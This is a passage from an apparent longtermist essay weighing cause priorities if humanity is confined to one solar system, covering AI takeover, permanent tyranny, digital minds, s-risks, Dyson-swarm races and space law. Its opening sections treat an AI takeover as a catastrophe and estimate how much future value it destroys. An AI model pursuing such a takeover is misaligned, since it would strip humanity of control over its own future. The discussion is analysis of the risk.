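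In the post's example, the universe can support valuable life for another 100 billion years. If only humans die out, a new intelligent species appears on Earth after half a billion years and creates 70% as much value per year as humans would have. If all life on Earth dies, aliens appear after 50 billion years and create 20% as much. Losing only humanity removes about 30% of the future's value, and losing all Earth life removes about 90% (the post prints 95%). An AI that spread through the universe and stopped the aliens too would remove 100%. Preventing that is about three times as important, per percentage point of risk, as preventing a catastrophe that kills only humans.

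The author admits that these inputs are guesses. Some changes are needed for a civilisation with one star. A takeover here could not harm aliens elsewhere, and aliens could not use the Sun after humanity had gone. A new species would have only about 4.5 billion years of steady sunlight left, of the five billion that remain today. The next table includes these changes and varies the chance that a new species appears. It gives new calculations of how many times worse a takeover is than human extinction by other means.

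| Chance of a new intelligent species on Earth | Cosmic baseline | Solar-system baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 10% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

The lower rows may be more realistic. One reader of the post notes that the brightening Sun could make Earth much less habitable in about 500 million years, as long as the author expects evolution to take. A later species might also lack fossil fuels. In any case, a factor of three is small compared with AI safety's 5,500-fold lead in cost-effectiveness over the pandemic plan.

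What the AI would do with the world matters more. The same reader would prefer leaving behind an AGI shaped by human thought to many other ways civilisation could end. If there is a 50% chance of a new species, takeover is the smaller loss in one solar system as long as the AI's future is worth more than about 32% of a human one. Nobody knows how to estimate the value of the AI's future, and it could be negative.

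### Permanent rule by a few

Humans could also lose control of the future to other humans. Dictatorships usually end because rulers die, subordinates rebel or ideas change. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI could remove these limits. A regime could store a detailed record of its goals, have AI systems carry them out, and keep many copies to detect and correct errors. The paper argues that such institutions could last for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

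In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the weakest points in his own case for the importance of this century and describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

Confinement changes the relative stakes of tyranny very little, because the share of the future lost depends largely on whether the tyranny is permanent. A tyranny that lasted a million years before giving way to a good society would use up only 0.02% of the Sun's remaining five billion years. Under the cosmic baseline, the same delay would put about 0.02% of the affectable universe out of reach. A permanent tyranny could ruin the whole future in either case.

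Confinement to one solar system might change how easily someone could gain control. The forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes three opportunities to do so: dominating Earth with AI, dominating the Sun's energy with a Dyson swarm, and reaching the rest of the galaxy first. The post guesses that the contest on Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future, the one for the Sun about 30%, and the one for the galaxy almost nothing, partly because whoever controls the Sun's energy could stop others from leaving. If these guesses are right, confinement removes only the contest that matters least.

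The contest for the Sun is dangerous because a swarm of solar collectors can grow quickly. In one model, the swarm's collecting area grows about 80-fold in four years. If someone spent $500 million to start a swarm, a rival would have to spend $40 billion to match it four years later.

That growth is close to a tripling every year. If two builders both tripled their collectors yearly until they had surrounded the Sun, a one-year lead would give the first builder 75% of the total, a two-year lead 90%, and a five-year lead 99.6%. With no other stars in reach, the second builder could not expand elsewhere, so these shares might be final.

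Some commenters doubt that anyone would get such a lead. One argues that every faction with the right machines would start growing immediately, since waiting a year would be ruinous. Another suspects that rapid growth on Earth could give someone overwhelming power before anyone reached the Sun's energy. If so, the author's 30% estimate is too high, but the danger of concentrated power would also come sooner.

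Whether people would share the Sun's energy depends on what they want. The Sun's output, divided equally among eight billion people, would give each of them more than 2,000 times the power that all of humanity uses now. People who mainly want comfort and security could easily share it and still have enough. But as Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out, some desires have no natural limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to build endless temples to a god. Rivalry can also make people want ever more, since many people can each want to be the richest.

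People with such desires would have as much reason to seize one star as to seize a galaxy. But confinement probably makes an attempt somewhat more likely, because rivals could not settle a dispute by moving away.

### Digital minds

Nearly all of the high estimate for the solar system is digital minds. If they have no moral status, meaning that nothing that happens to them matters for their own sake, the total falls to what biological people alone can reach. On Newberry's recalculated figures, it falls 10,000-fold for the solar system and 5,000-fold for the cosmos. Whether digital minds have moral status is therefore about equally important under both baselines.

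A civilisation confined to one solar system has less room to hedge between theories of consciousness. With billions of stars, it could give some to people and others to digital minds. In the solar system, the two would compete for material, since asteroids could become either radiators for computers or shielding for habitats. Even so, an even split would let each group achieve roughly half of what it could have with the whole system, without staking everything on one theory.

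A solar system that supports 10^30 digital minds could be a catastrophe if they can suffer and their owners are allowed to treat them as property. Forethought includes digital minds' legal rights among the decisions that might become permanent soon after AGI. It suggests that major treaties on digital rights and space resources should expire unless governments renew them. That seems sensible because the evidence about consciousness is poor and may improve.

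### Suffering on a large scale

Researchers use the term "s-risks" for risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. *Thoughts on space colonisation*, an essay on the website s-risks.org, argues that the important factor is the technological capacity to create suffering, not spreading through space. Mining, exploration and small colonies are not s-risks. A society with no interest in living away from Earth could still use matter and energy in space to create beings that suffer.

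The essay accepts that some sources of suffering grow with the human population. For example, more people would probably eat more meat, which would expand factory farming. Spreading wild animals or artificial life to other worlds might also be much cheaper than settling humans there.

Digital suffering needs only a large supply of computing power, so it doesn't depend on reaching other stars. Forethought imagines a future it calls "Common-sense Infernotopia", in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings in excruciating pain.

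Other scenarios depend on having many independent societies. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* says that if billions of civilisations did as they liked, some would almost certainly use a whole Dyson swarm to run tortured minds. If the chance were one in a million for each star system, this would happen in about a thousand of a billion systems, but it would probably never happen if there were only one.

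The expected share of systems is one in a million with or without confinement, so the balance between happiness and suffering stays the same for someone who adds them up. But confinement makes the existence of even one such place a remote possibility instead of a near certainty. Someone who thinks no such place should ever exist therefore has a much stronger reason to welcome it.

Forethought also considers the view that there is a limit to how good the future can be but not to how bad. Suppose a happy society of 100 billion people is already close to that limit. The reachable universe contains roughly 10^22 star systems, so the worst possible future could be more than 10^22 times as bad as that society is good. Even a 10^-22 chance of it would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

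Confinement to one solar system makes the worst future much smaller and removes most of the imbalance, but it makes this view only slightly easier to accept. Even around one star, 2 × 10^23 suffering digital minds would outnumber 100 billion happy people by two trillion to one. If each mind's life were as bad as each person's was good, a chance of more than one in two trillion of that outcome would make the expected value of survival negative.

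People who hold less extreme views still disagree about how much to prioritise s-risks. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, estimates that suffering deserves about four to ten times as much weight as happiness. Though far from certain, he suspects that improving good futures is generally a higher priority than preventing terrible ones, partly because projects that reliably reduce s-risks are so hard to find.

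### Rules for the Sun and for other stars

Greaves and Tarsney discuss several ways to encourage the settlement of space, including research on propulsion, test bases on the Moon and Mars, and laws that make settlement attractive to everyone involved. One reason to do this quickly is that galaxies keep moving out of reach, but that reason doesn't apply if nobody can leave the solar system. Faster settlement would then only fill the solar system sooner, and laws about other stars would serve no purpose.

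This assumes that physics prevents people from leaving the solar system. If they could leave but chose not to, they would have to ban interstellar launches, and every later generation would have to enforce the ban.

Rules for the Sun's energy and nearby matter gain importance, because they would govern all the resources of the future instead of those of one star among at least 10^21. Current law leaves much of this unsettled. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that every step towards a private Dyson swarm already has a legal precedent. American law and the Artemis Accords, a US-led agreement on space exploration, let companies mine asteroids. The Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions brought asteroid material back to Earth with little objection, and the Parker Solar Probe already collects sunlight in orbit around the Sun.

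Governments disagree about who should own such resources. According to Brookings Register's *Capitalism and the cosmos* (2025), the 1979 Moon Agreement failed to gain the support of the major space powers, and no global body has clear authority. Russia and China argue that space is common property, while the United States and several of its partners license companies to use space resources.

This is becoming more urgent as companies plan to put AI hardware in orbit. Forethought thinks this would be "a fairly big deal" for AI governance if it involved a meaningful share of new computing power. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026), a paper from Cambridge's Bennett School, compares today's space companies to the East India Companies of the Age of Sail and warns that firms on a frontier can gain concentrated market power and exploit unclear laws.

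Good rules for a Dyson swarm would have to cover light as well as orbits. Collectors close to the Sun shade those farther out, so an orbit is worth little if a rival can build closer to the Sun. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* predicts a race inwards until heat prevents building any closer. Limiting each owner's share of the light would deal with this more directly than property rights in orbits.

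Inspections might help too. The author is about 20% confident that a builder could disguise the early stages as asteroid mining, though probably not for long. Forethought mentions a temporary ban on acquiring resources in space, which would give people time to agree on how to divide them.

These measures can work only if nobody has already taken control on Earth, because an AI or a dictator with that much power could ignore them. By the author's guesses, they affect at most about 30% of the long-term future, and much less if growth on Earth decides the contest first.

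### A better future or a safer one

MacAskill treats the value of the future as the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the quality of the future if people do avoid it. He measures quality as a fraction of the best feasible future. In his example, the chance of survival is 80% and the expected quality is 10%. Eliminating all the risk would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best feasible future. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

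Shrinking every future by the same factor leaves that ratio at 36. But confinement also changes which future is the best feasible one. A happy civilisation that stays around the Sun achieves almost none of its potential if other stars are within reach, but might be close to the best possible if they are not.

Suppose MacAskill's 10% came from a 50% chance of settling other stars and an expected quality of 20% among civilisations that do. If other stars are out of reach and people fill the solar system equally well, expected quality rises to 20%. Eliminating the risk then adds 4 percentage points, and perfecting the surviving futures adds 64. Improving quality still adds more, but 16 times as much rather than 36.

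Improving the quality of the future may be hard even if there is more room for improvement. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his position, and he claims only that work on quality is in the same range of priority as work on survival. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. Greaves and Tarsney are more doubtful, because people have spent thousands of years trying to change values and institutions in competing directions, and improvements may not last.

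Reducing extinction risk can also conflict with improving the quality of the future. Forethought imagines a world government that would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons but make civilisation 5% worse at all future times. The gain in survival is worth 1% of the future's value and the loss in quality is 5%, so the government would make the future worse in expectation, whatever the future's size. Including the 80 million present lives it would save in expectation makes the government worthwhile only if fewer than two billion future lives are at stake.

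Forethought uses the example against "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule works best if nearly all futures are either excellent or close to worthless. Forethought doubts this, partly because groups with different values may divide the available resources. If one group used its share of the Sun well and the others wasted theirs, the future's value could fall anywhere between those extremes. A slightly larger share for the first group would then improve the future without preventing a catastrophe.

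A commenter on *Against Maxipok* objects that this criticism confuses a strong version of the rule with a weaker one. Reducing existential risk could be a useful guide for most decisions even if other things also matter. The objection seems fair, and if so, the world-government example shows only that the rule has exceptions.

### Misuse and near-term harm

If someone misused AI to design a pandemic that killed everyone, the loss would include the whole future. Fraud, most cyberattacks and job losses mainly harm people alive now. Work on these harms becomes more important relative to long-term projects only if the far future no longer dominates the calculation, and confining the future to one solar system does not shrink it enough for that.

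A policy's immediate effects on people could gain weight if long-term projects achieve much less than their supporters expect. Greaves and Tarsney contrast long-term benefits that are 10 to 15 orders of magnitude larger than near-term ones with benefits that are only one or two orders larger. In the second case, a policy's slight, indirect effects on existential risk may matter less than its immediate effects.

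Under the low solar-system value, Tarsney's estimate of what money can achieve implies that AI safety is only about 1,600 times as cost-effective as bednets. A project with a thousandth of AI safety's effect on the future would be only about 1.6 times as cost-effective as bednets, so near-term benefits could easily determine whether it is worth funding. Someone who counts only present lives would give near-term harms far more weight, regardless of how many stars humanity could reach.

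### The priorities compared

The table shows how each priority changes, relative to other long-term work, when someone replaces the cosmic baseline with the solar-system baseline.

| Priority | Change | Reason | Confidence | Main disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing AI takeover, compared with other extinction | Slightly down | A takeover could no longer harm other civilisations | Medium | Whether another species would replace humanity, and what an AI's own future would be worth |
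| Preventing permanent rule by a few | Same or slightly up | Rivals could not move to another star | Medium | Whether the Sun's energy matters if someone already dominates Earth |
| Moral status and treatment of digital minds | Same | They make up most of the largest totals at both scales | High | Whether computers can be conscious |
| Preventing suffering caused by one powerful actor | Same | It needs computing power, not many stars | High | MacAskill puts more weight on improving good futures than many s-risk researchers do |
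| Preventing suffering among many independent civilisations | Down for people who want no such place to exist, otherwise the same | Fewer societies could cause it, but the expected share stays the same | Medium | Whether enough happiness elsewhere could make up for it |
| Rules for settling other stars | Down to nothing if travel is impossible, up if people choose to stay | They would have no purpose in the first case and would maintain confinement in the second | High | Greaves and Tarsney see a plausible case for encouraging settlement, while *3 stages of competition for the long term future* urges caution |
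| Rules for the Sun's energy and nearby matter | Up | They would cover the whole future | Medium | Whether anyone could get a decisive lead in space |
| Improving the quality of the future, compared with survival | Slightly down | Staying around the Sun would no longer waste most of humanity's potential | Low | MacAskill and Trammell rate the two as comparable, while Greaves and Tarsney doubt that improvements would last |
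| Reducing misuse and near-term harm | Same, unless long-term work is far less effective than its supporters think | Even one star leaves a very large future | High | How much a given amount of spending reduces existential risk |
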